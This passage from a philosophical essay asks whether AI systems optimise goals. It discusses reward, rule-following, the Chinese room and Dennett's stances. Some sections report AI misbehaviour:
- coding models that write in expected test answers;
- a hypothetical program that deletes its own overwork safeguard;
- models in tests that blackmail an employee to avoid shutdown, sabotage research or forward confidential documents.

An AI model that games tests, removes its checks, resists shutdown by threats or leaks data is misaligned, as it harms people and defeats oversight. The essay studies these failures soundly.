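Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes a corresponding argument about AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In reinforcement learning, a training program gives a network a numerical reward for good behaviour. Turner disputes the natural assumption that the trained network's goal is to get this reward. He argues that reward changes the network during training, and need not be what the network pursues afterwards.

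Training a network with rewards can give it a habit without creating anything in it that represents reward. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and answer B otherwise. At w = 0, the probability of A is 50%. Whenever the network answers A, one standard training rule adds to w the reward multiplied by the probability of B (and by a step size, here 1). If the network answers A and the reward is 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability of A to 62%. A second rewarded A raises it to 71%. If training stops there, the network goes on answering A about 71% of the time whether or not anyone rewards it.

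A larger network could learn to represent reward and pursue it. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can have only one. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would have to prefer the reward signal to the pizza.

An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows that a trained network may not pursue what its trainers rewarded. They trained a network to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right rather than to go to the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a small percentage of the training games was enough to correct this. The experiment produced a real case of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues imagined with their maze and red doors.

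In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to training methods that adjust the network's behaviour directly, as in the example above. The limit matters because if a system learns to predict reward and then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, predicted reward is its target.

Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that a network was unlikely to learn to value reward because it would know nothing about reward early in training. But a language model has already read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek it. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one by accident. Developers often see models cheat, for example when a coding model writes in the expected test answers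 instead of a working program. Turner doesn't count this as reward optimisation, because he thinks the model is doing the task in an unintended way rather than trying to control the reward signal. He admits that researchers have no reliable way to tell which motive produced a given action, so the evidence for his prediction is limited.

Even if Turner is right, a network may have some other goal. His argument shows only that nobody can infer that goal from the reward.

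### Goals as summaries of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against the fear that training will produce AIs that secretly plot against people. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that an AI learns many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and that a goal is only a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They contrast this with "goal realism", the view that a goal is a separate thing inside the system that explains the system's behaviour. In an extreme version of goal realism, the system has a "goal slot", and the rest of its machinery would pursue any new goal put into the slot just as well as the old one.

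Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because a system with one would have to retain information that matters only for goals it doesn't have, and give up shortcuts that suit the goal it does have. They also say that networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable modules. This is a good argument about a network with one narrow task, but it is weaker for a language-model agent, whose users keep giving it new tasks. Much of what training rewards in such an agent is the ability to take on new goals.

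They also argue that even an explicit internal objective might not be the system's real goal. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model proposes only a few plans, the system's behaviour depends largely on what the model tends to suggest. If it proposes a huge number, they expect the system to find plans that exploit flaws in the second network, such as one that tells staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They do not expect the system to hack the hospital's computers or blackmail its managers, because the second network learned to score plans from ordinary medical examples.

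The example shows that a score may not measure what its label suggests, but it is poor evidence that the score is unimportant. The planner is an optimiser with a badly chosen objective, because the score has more influence over what the planner does as the number of proposals grows, and only the score can explain why it recommends endless cleaning.

Goal reductionism is more plausible for networks without such a component. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes language models as mixtures of crude heuristics and more general mechanisms. The models' behaviour is also often inconsistent. One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay thought their view was mostly true of language models and false of people. Another accepted their main point about training but called the attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism".

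### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) applies the toolbox idea to AI development as a whole. He proposes that AI could become far more capable than people as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task such as translating a text or designing a part. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. Some services might be agents, but the collection would not need an agent in charge. Superintelligence is usually pictured instead as a single agent pursuing a goal of its own.

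Drexler argues that such a collection is not equivalent to an agent that maximises a utility function, even if every service in it could count as a small rational agent. Similarly, the bakers and plumbers in a city may each pursue clear aims, but the city as a whole need not maximise anything.

Drexler also maintained that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. He acknowledged in 2019 that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services needed more study. Developers have since built many general-purpose agents on top of language models, and one model now translates, writes code and plans, so the services have not stayed as separate as his model might suggest. In 2023, when GPT-4 was available, Drexler still described general intelligence as a property that flexible systems of services can have,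 and still wanted people to understand those systems through their structure and the work they do.

### Choosing tools and making new ones

Critics of the toolbox view can argue that tools need a user. A mechanic repairing a car has to choose a wrench, and make one if none fits. On this view, whatever plays the mechanic's role in a mind is the intelligence, and it looks a lot like an optimiser.

Often a situation can trigger an action without any comparison of alternatives. The robot Herbert's hand, for example, closed when something came between its fingers. Minsky described how conflicts could be settled without such a comparison. If the agents Builder and Wrecker keep obstructing each other, the agent above them, Play, grows weaker, and another agent such as Sleep may take over without any part of the mind having to calculate whether sleeping is better than playing.

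The choice between heuristics is harder to explain, since several may apply to the same question. Todd and Gigerenzer reply that each heuristic suits only certain tasks, so there are few to choose from, and that the choice need not involve calculating costs and benefits. But they admitted in 2000 that they had not yet explained how the mind picks one. *SSL: A Theory of How People Learn to Select Strategies* (2006), by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, proposes that people are more likely to use a strategy that has worked before. This needs no planning, but it does give each strategy a running score, and over time people come to favour the strategies that score best.

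Todd and Gigerenzer suggest making new tools by recombining old ones. The same stopping rule can serve in several heuristics, and one heuristic can become the first step of another, as recognition does in take-the-best. Drexler similarly includes "the service of developing new services" among his AI services. Neither Drexler nor Todd and Gigerenzer explain how the mind or the service distinguishes good new combinations from bad ones. Trying out some of the many possible combinations and keeping those that work is search. Todd and Gigerenzer concede that the creative work behind scientific theories and sophisticated inventions probably lies beyond simple heuristics.

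The toolbox view can answer this objection by counting search as one more tool. Gigerenzer (2008) includes some principles of logic and probability in the toolbox alongside the heuristics, so there is no obvious reason to exclude planning. A person might search carefully for a way to fix a leaking roof, judging the options only by their effect on the roof, and then go back to habit. This reply is enough to defend the claim that no single optimiser runs the whole mind, but not the stronger claim that nothing in the mind optimises.

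### Are the tools themselves optimal?

Another reply accepts that people use heuristics and asks why they have these heuristics and not others. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) answer in *Resource-Rational Analysis* that good heuristics make the best use of limited time and computing power. A researcher using their method first states the problem that a mind has to solve, then lists the procedures it could run and what each would cost. The prediction is that the mind will use the procedure with the highest value of

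expected value of the result − expected cost of computing it

The averages from the 20 data sets illustrate this. Suppose a correct answer scores 10 points and each cue looked up deducts 0.1. Take-the-best is right 71% of the time on new data and uses 2.4 cues, so it scores an average of 7.1 − 0.24 = 6.86 points per question. Regression is right 68% of the time and uses 7.7 cues, so it scores 6.8 − 0.77 = 6.03. Guessing scores 5. If each cue deducts a whole point instead, take-the-best scores only 4.7, and guessing is the best policy.

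In *An Automatic Method for Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2017), Lieder, Paul Krueger and Griffiths used a computer to solve problems of this type. People in their experiment chose between gambles and had to uncover information one piece at a time. The computer rediscovered take-the-best as a good strategy under some conditions and found a new heuristic that combined it with satisficing. On this account, an optimiser would choose the heuristics in the toolbox for a mind with limited resources.

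Todd and Gigerenzer had objected to earlier theories of the same type. They argue that working out whether one more piece of information is worth gathering can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem. They also quote Simon's own protest that "bounded rationality is not the study of optimization in relation to task environments". This is a strong objection to the idea that people do this calculation before every decision, but Lieder and Griffiths's theory does not depend on that idea. Researchers can calculate the best heuristic, while the people who use it may have got it from evolution or experience.

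Todd and Gigerenzer also raise a stronger objection: in many real situations nobody knows the best strategy, and different assumptions about the person's aims make different strategies optimal. A researcher who can decide afterwards how heavily to weigh time and effort could make almost any habit look like the best use of limited resources. The analysis is therefore informative only if the researcher fixes those weights in advance and the predictions then hold, as the main ones did in the gambling experiment. Gigerenzer has since put more emphasis on uncertainty. In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he accepts that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined tasks such as chess and Go, and defends simple heuristics for situations in which the future may not resemble the past.

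Even a perfectly optimised toolbox would not have to be an optimiser. The bottle cap described earlier has the best shape its designer could find, but it doesn't search for anything. If a person's heuristics came from evolution, the optimising happened before that person was born. But people who learn for themselves which shortcuts work do some of the optimising. For example, a new nurse might try several ways of deciding which patient to see first and keep the one that works best, though she is comparing only a few rules for one part of her job.

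## The claim that an AI is its code and does not follow it

Yudkowsky argues in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) that "The program is the AI." People often imagine that an AI reads its program and then decides how far to go along with it, much as a nurse can try out several rules and drop any of them. In Yudkowsky's view, there is no separate reader inside the AI to look over the instructions. If he is right, it is misleading to say that an AI "only follows its code", since that suggests the AI and its code are separate things.

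### No reader behind the program

Yudkowsky retells stories from people who taught programming to beginners. One student's program printed a shopping total before the lines that calculated it, so it always printed zero. The student protested that the computer should put the lines in the right order, because the right solution was obvious. Another student had to write a program that worked out a cookie recipe for any number of people, and began it with an instruction to preheat the oven. Others filled their programs with comments asking the computer to put letters on the screen, although computers ignore comments. All these students expected the computer to understand what they meant.

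Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake on a larger scale when they imagine building a very fast processor and telling it to make whatever chess moves it thinks best. A processor without code does nothing, even if someone tells it to do whatever it wants. Deep Blue played better chess than its makers, but each of its moves resulted from a chain of causes that started with their code.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay mainly to answer a common worry about "friendly" AI, meaning AI with good values. The worry is that an AI able to edit its own code would remove any constraints people had put there. He argues that the decision to remove them could only come from the code as it stood before the edit.

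Suppose a program draws up a hospital's rota and edits its own code whenever it predicts that the edit will raise its score. A separate check stops it from giving any nurse more than 40 hours a week. It can fill 50 shifts with the check and 60 without it, but filling 60 would overwork four nurses. If the score is the number of shifts filled, the program deletes the check, because that raises the score from 50 to 60. If the score also deducts five points for each overworked nurse, the program keeps the check, because deleting it would lower the score from 50 to 40. It won't delete the deduction either, because it would then go on to delete the check, and it evaluates the resulting rota by its present score, which is still 40.

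The worry is justified for some designs. If a program's score ignores overwork and a check limits that score, the program will remove the check, although it has no innate desire for freedom. Yudkowsky advises avoiding such designs. He says a friendly AI is not a selfish AI with a conscience added to restrain it: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI." He still considers it very hard to build the conscience correctly.

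*Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, a short forum post, objects that machine learning has made the argument outdated, because developers no longer write the whole system by hand and often don't understand what they have made. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI will do what its makers intended, but Yudkowsky did not claim that it would. His chain of causes includes whatever the system takes in through its senses, so it allows for learning. A behaviour that nobody foresaw can still come entirely from the code and the data.

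### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Part of the confusion comes from the word "follow", which has two meanings. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) distinguished between fitting a rule and being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule accurately describes it, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, as when a cook reads and follows a recipe.

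Quine imagines two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. The books' rules differ but allow exactly the same sentences, so the boys from both schools speak alike. Both sets of rules fit all the boys, but each set guides only the half who learned it. Both sets also fit native English speakers, but guide none of them.

A computer's processor is between the stone and the cook. It can't state its instructions, so they don't guide it in Quine's sense, but they do more than describe it. Changing a stored program changes how the processor behaves, whereas stones fall as before if someone alters the law of falling bodies in a physics book. The processor is more like a player piano, in which the holes in a paper roll determine which notes sound, though nothing in the piano reads music. A processor likewise executes code without consulting it, and the program doesn't consult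 the code either, because it is the code.

Quine was suspicious of such in-between cases in people. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers have one particular set of grammatical rules unconsciously in mind. Quine asked what evidence could favour that set over another that allowed the same sentences. Asking the speakers which set they had in mind would not help, because it was unclear what the question meant. He thought the evidence would have to come from the speakers' other dispositions, such as which rewordings of a sentence they accept.

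The evidence is easier to get with a computer. The two programs for the square root of two give the same output, but anyone can find out which one is running by inspecting the memory, or by overwriting the stored number halfway through and seeing what happens. There is a fact about which procedure produces the behaviour, even when two procedures fit it equally well.

Ludwig Wittgenstein had a more general argument that following a rule cannot always involve interpreting it. His example was a signpost. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, explains that if walkers could follow a signpost only by interpreting it, they would have to interpret that interpretation too, and so on for ever. Wittgenstein concluded that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People who have learned the custom of using signposts go where they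 point without interpreting them.

An inner reader of code would lead to the same regress. It would need a procedure for reading, and that procedure would be another program that needs a reader. At some point a mechanism has to act without first interpreting its instructions.

It can still be unclear which rule a mechanism is carrying out. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem famous with an invented operation called "quaddition". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it, quaddition gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past sums fit both operations. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant addition, and argued that pointing to a machine inside the person that embodies addition would not answer the question.

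Even if an AI is identical with its program and runs every step exactly as written, people can still disagree about whether it is doing what it is supposed to do. For example, an adding circuit that stores each result in eight bits can only represent the numbers from 0 to 255, and starts again from 0 after 255, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100. It may be adding badly, or it may be correctly carrying out a different operation, addition that wraps round at 256. The wiring is the same on either description, but people who wanted ordinary addition call the answer a mistake.

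### The man in the Chinese room

In the best-known argument about rule-following machines, John Searle imagines a person inside the machine. He was responding to Roger Schank's story-understanding programs. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of a restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some people concluded that the program understood the story.

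Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules identify symbols by their shapes and specify which ones to hand back in reply. With good enough rules, his replies look just like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word, and he argues that a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has.

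In the Chinese room, Searle is guided by rules in Quine's full sense because he reads them and can state them, while a processor does neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* marks this difference by writing that a computer "follows" a program "in some sense". If the program is the AI, Searle plays the part of the processor, and no one needs to suppose that the processor understands Chinese.

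This is close to the "systems reply", which Searle himself discusses. On this reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese for "hamburger". He finds it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it in combination with bits of paper. He also argues that the systems reply is circular, because its only evidence for understanding is that the system gives the right answers.

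The philosopher David Cole gives a reason to separate Searle from the system even after Searle has memorised it. Suppose someone asks in Chinese what Searle had for breakfast, or what he thinks of Mao. The answers depend on the program, not on Searle's own memories or opinions. If anyone here understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of the language can't settle whether anyone understands it. Cole's argument exposes a gap in Searle's, but it does not show that anyone does understand.

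If the AI is the program, any understanding would belong to the program, but it may not have any. It is easier to tell whether the room optimises. In 1948, Alan Turing described a chess program that a person who didn't know how to play could carry out on paper. If the instructions involve looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions, the person and the paper together search for a good move.

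### Would a clever machine carry out a badly written goal?

Yudkowsky also used the ghost argument in a dispute about badly written goals. He imagined a neural network that learns to recognise smiling faces, and a superintelligent AI whose goal is to produce whatever the network labels as smiling. He suggested that the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was imagining a ghost that would read the code, see what the code was supposed to do and correct it.

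Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, takes Hibbard's side. He points out that the correction doesn't need a ghost, because another part of the program, which he calls checking code, could compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accuses Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks everything else, when a designer could give it a low priority.

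Loosemore thinks these scenarios seem plausible only because people assume a particular design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge and goals as statements with clear meanings, and maximises a utility function. His alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, consists of many small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A person reading bad handwriting does something similar. A smudged letter might be an "a" or a "u", but the letters around it make one word more likely, and that word makes the "a" more likely. In Loosemore's design, goals would also be spread over many elements, so a plan to put everyone on a dopamine drip would conflict with much else in the system. He says that people are already intelligences of this kind, and that there are about seven billion of them. This example is not entirely reassuring,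 since some people have pursued terrible plans with great persistence.

Loosemore also argues that the logical design contradicts itself. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet in these scenarios it treats its conclusions as beyond question even when its makers object. He expects such a machine to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself along the lines of his alternative.

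Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He replied that a highly intelligent system might understand what its programmers meant, but would act on their intentions only if its decision-making gave those intentions weight. The programmers would have to build that in before the system was clever enough to help. Even an instruction to adopt the right values later would need code specifying which values those were.

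Bensinger is right that knowledge does not automatically change a goal. Suppose a chess program's database includes the fact that its owner wants a child to win. If the program chooses moves only by their chance of winning, it will beat the child. Loosemore's contradiction doesn't arise, because the program can be uncertain about every fact it has stored and still choose moves by their chance of winning. The goal is not one of its beliefs, so evidence about what the owner wants does not show the goal to be false.

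But Loosemore is right that designers can connect the two, by writing a program that looks up what the owner wants and chooses its moves accordingly. Whether this would remain reliable in a system much cleverer than its designers is an engineering question that the ghost argument cannot settle.

### Which part of a language model is the AI?

The claim that "the program is the AI" is harder to interpret for a language model, because several things might count as its program. One way to compare them is to ask what would change if someone replaced only one of them.

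| Candidate | What it is | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | The code that adjusted the weights | None on a finished model |
| Inference program | The code that runs an input through the weights to produce each token | Little, if the new code does the same arithmetic |
| Weights | The numbers that training set | A different model |
| Running computation | The processing behind one particular conversation | That conversation changes and others continue |
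| Trained character | The assistant that users talk to | Different manner and values, with much of the same knowledge |

The training program is a poor candidate for being the AI, since it has stopped running before anyone uses the model. The same inference program can often run quite different models. The weights distinguish one model from another, but on their own they are only a file of numbers. Together, the weights and the inference program make up a definite procedure for turning inputs into outputs, so they best match what Yudkowsky meant by "the program", though engineers wrote very little of that procedure by hand.

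Users, however, usually mean the character when they talk about an AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the Chinese room lists ChatGPT, along with characters in video games, as an example of a virtual agent, which a running system creates but which is distinct from the hardware and the program. Research at Anthropic gives some support for distinguishing its model from its character, Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put the model Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They also found that models gave different answers when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The same weights can evidently produce more than one character, and training had not fully attached the model to the intended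 one.

An AI's values may not sit in a separate part of its program. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, once hoped for a utility function that describes human values and that engineers could plug into a separate planner. *The AI is the model* (2019) explains why he gave up. To represent that Charlie wants to go to the gym, an AI needs concepts of Charlie, of going and of a gym, and those belong to its whole model of the world. A utility function defined over possible histories of the universe would avoid those concepts, but it would be too big to build or use. The planner would therefore have to keep using the model, and the two would grow "like two trees growing intertwined" if engineers trained the whole system together.

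Steiner describes a system that learns human values, and his argument doesn't apply to every AI. The hospital planner that Belrose and Pope imagined has a separate network that scores its plans, and engineers could replace that network. But Steiner's argument makes it less likely that a language model's values are stored in one place where someone could read or replace them.

### Instructions in plain words

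The beginners in Yudkowsky's stories could now often get what they wanted from a language model by asking it to put some letters on the screen, or by giving it a jumbled program and complaining that it prints zero. A model can also now act on the instruction "Make whatever chess moves you think are best."

An AI can now follow instructions in a literal sense. Developers give a model written instructions, such as "answer in French", in a text called the system prompt. The model can state an instruction, and its replies change if someone removes it. This looks like guidance in Quine's sense, unless one insists, as Searle would, that the model doesn't know what the words mean. The model may also refuse an instruction, much as people imagined the ghost would.

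Yudkowsky's point still holds, because there is no separate agent behind the model. The weights and the inference program do the reading and refusing, and they do not read themselves. He wrote that programmers would have to build "that-which-sees from scratch", and developers have since done this by training networks on enormous amounts of text.

The effect of an instruction therefore depends on the dispositions that training has left in the model. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) measured how often language-model agents misbehaved under different prompts. With an explicit goal and no ethical guidance, the rate was 70.3%. Adding a deontological (duty-based) framework reduced it slightly, to 65.6%. Adding virtue ethics raised it to 92.9%, and adding a utilitarian framework to 98.7%, possibly because agents used the overall benefit to justify harmful actions. Leaving the goal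 implicit helped far more than any of the ethical frameworks, reducing the rate to 44.2%.

### How written principles become dispositions

Developers can also use written principles to change the model itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of turning such principles into behaviour.

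Their tests gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, an AI with access to a company's emails learns that an employee plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. One model wrote in its reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail", then went ahead because being shut down would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal. This resembles what Bensinger described, since the model recognised the objection and did not give it enough weight. It is also a problem for Loosemore, because a neural network spreads its knowledge and dispositions over very many elements, as his swarm design does, and this did not prevent the threat.

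The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new examples by adding instructions to a model's system prompt while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted those instructions before using the responses for training. These responses contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

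In this procedure, the instructions guided the writing of the examples, but the model being trained was never given the instructions. It acquired a tendency to behave as they described. In a passage quoted in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars calls behaviour of this type "pattern-governed", meaning that it shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced", and not because anyone intends to produce the pattern. The model's behaviour does more than fit a rule, because the written rule is part of the reason the behaviour exists. Similarly, one of Quine's Danish boys might forget his grammar book in later life and go on speaking the English it taught him.

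In another set of examples, which was less like the tests, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A model first drafted each reply, then rewrote it to match the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this set worked as well as training on an enlarged version of the previous set with about 28 times as much text. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with the rewriting and 19% without it.

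Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to behave best, so they had apparently done more than memorise it.

Training on close copies of the tests brought the blackmail rate of the production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 near zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than later models whose training included the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing examples alone. The results suggest that the broader methods produced a general disposition rather than a collection of narrow habits, although the researchers say they do not fully understand why the methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models,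 and their tests cover a limited range of situations.

Training a model on written rules can also change its behaviour in ways the rules don't specify. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, trained to have characters based on written rules. These versions reliably refused harmful requests, but between 15% and 40.5% of their answers showed subtle misalignment, depending on how the rules were written, compared with 1% for the original model. In one test, two of them forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model declined to do. Developers therefore can't reliably predict a model's character from the constitution it is trained on, and have to test the model to find out.

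### A sorting routine is its code too

Mergesort is its code as completely as any AI is, with no separate part that reads the instruction to merge two halves and decides whether to obey. The same is true of both programs for the square root of two, although only one of them moves towards a target. Being identical to its code therefore doesn't show whether an AI is an optimiser or a toolbox, and it can't be what makes a system intelligent. If anything sets intelligence apart from other algorithms, it must be something that some programs do and mergesort doesn't, such as learning from experience.

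## The view that "optimiser" is a way of predicting a system

Even someone with a chess program's complete code can usually predict its moves better by asking what would help it win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of minds on such predictions. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if people can predict it reliably by assuming it has them. "Optimiser" would then refer to a successful way of predicting a system, not to any particular machinery inside it.

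### Three stances

Dennett calls a method of prediction a stance, and he describes three. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the observer knows about the thing's composition. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will do what its designer intended. For example, the owner of an alarm clock expects it to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that people take the same stance towards a computer when they treat it as an object designed to fulfil certain functions.

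An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. For example, a player who leaves her queen undefended can predict that a chess program will take it, even if she has never seen the program's code.

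Each shortcut adds a way for the prediction to be wrong. The design stance fails if the clock is broken, and the intentional stance fails if the chess program plays badly. People accept the risk because predicting from physics would take far too long.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can only make good guesses about. On the second, it is like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett takes a position between the two, arguing that the pattern in people's behaviour is objective but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see it.

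Dennett illustrates this with a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. A human overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, and would still be missing something about the couple despite having every physical fact. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's claim that the human's success would strike anyone without the intentional strategy as "marvelous and inexplicable".

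### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what the Martian is missing by comparing descriptions of a picture. A bit map describes a picture by listing the colour of every dot. A checkerboard can be described much more briefly by giving the size of the squares and the two colours. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

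Patterns also vary in strength. Geometry Matters reproduces six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each with more random noise than the last. Each image takes up 65 KB as a bit map. A compression program reduces the clean one to 1 KB and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 KB, but it can't compress the last one at all. A noisy board is in effect described as "a checkerboard, except for these dots", and as the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than the bit map.

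Describing a system by its goal works the same way. "It plays to win, except for these blunders" is a good description of a chess player who rarely blunders, but it is useless for someone who moves pieces at random. Dennett also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that both could be real.

### Weighing an agent against a device

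Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by how its inputs lead to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. The same system can be described both ways, so they compare how well each description accounts for what it does.

A stone is clearly a device. Saying that it falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. The thermostat, as explained earlier, is a borderline case. AlphaGo's policy network is much easier to describe by its goal, although it only reacts to the current position.

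The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a range of possible devices, and work out how probable the observed behaviour is on average if the system is one of them.
2. Do the same for a range of possible agents, each with a goal and some chance of failing to choose the best action.
3. Apply Bayes' rule. If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "agent" is the agent likelihood divided by the sum of the two.

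In their test world, a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with four coloured balloons. Suppose it moves right ten times and reaches the blue balloon, and that each move was the single best way to get there.

A device responds to its situation in some fixed but unknown way, with occasional lapses. At first, all four moves are equally likely, so the probability of a move right is 1/4. Each move right makes another more likely, and the probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on, up to 10/13 for the tenth. The probability of ten moves right in a row is the product of these, 1/286.

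An agent might want any of the four balloons, so the probability that it wants the blue one is 1/4. Nobody knows at first how reliably it picks the best move, so the probability that it does is 1/2 for the first move, then 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11, and multiplying by the 1/4 for the balloon gives 1/44. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87%.

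Now suppose it goes straight past the balloon when the best move was to turn back. The first such move has a probability of 11/14 for the device but only 1/36 for the agent, because the agent's 1/12 chance of a mistake is split equally among three wrong moves.

| Moves to the right | Likelihood as an agent | Likelihood as a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all towards the balloon | 1 in 24 | 1 in 56 | 70% |
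| 10, reaching the balloon | 1 in 44 | 1 in 286 | 87% |
| 11, one of them past it | 1 in 1,584 | 1 in 364 | 19% |
| 12, two of them past it | 1 in 30,888 | 1 in 455 | 1.5% |
| 20, ten of them past it | 1 in 916 billion | 1 in 1,771 | about 2 in a billion |

For the last row, the agent likelihood is 1 ÷ (4 × 21 × 184,756 × 3¹⁰), where 184,756 is the number of ways to place ten good moves among twenty. The agent description does so badly because it makes a definite prediction, that the triangle will turn round, which is repeatedly wrong.

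These figures assume that all four goals are equally likely, that every level of reliability is equally likely, that the device's situation counts as the same throughout, and that no move happens to serve another goal. The table also leaves out the other three balloons. Including them raises the last figure to about two in a hundred million, because after twenty moves the triangle is no worse at pursuing a balloon it has always ignored than at pursuing the blue one. In the paper's set-up, a device's situation consists of its last move and what is in front of it, so facing the balloon is a new situation, which raises the 87% to 95%.

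A more important assumption is that the list of goals is complete. If the triangle wanted to reach the far wall, all twenty moves would be excellent, but the list doesn't include that goal, so the calculation classifies the triangle as a device.

### The paper's own trials

Orseau and colleagues ran the calculation on several kinds of movement. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of the likelihoods, so a figure one point lower means a likelihood about 2.7 times higher.

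| Movement | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of the results match what people would probably say. In the third, the triangle is classified as an agent even though it takes nearly twice as long as it needs to reach the balloon. The balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is evidence of a goal.

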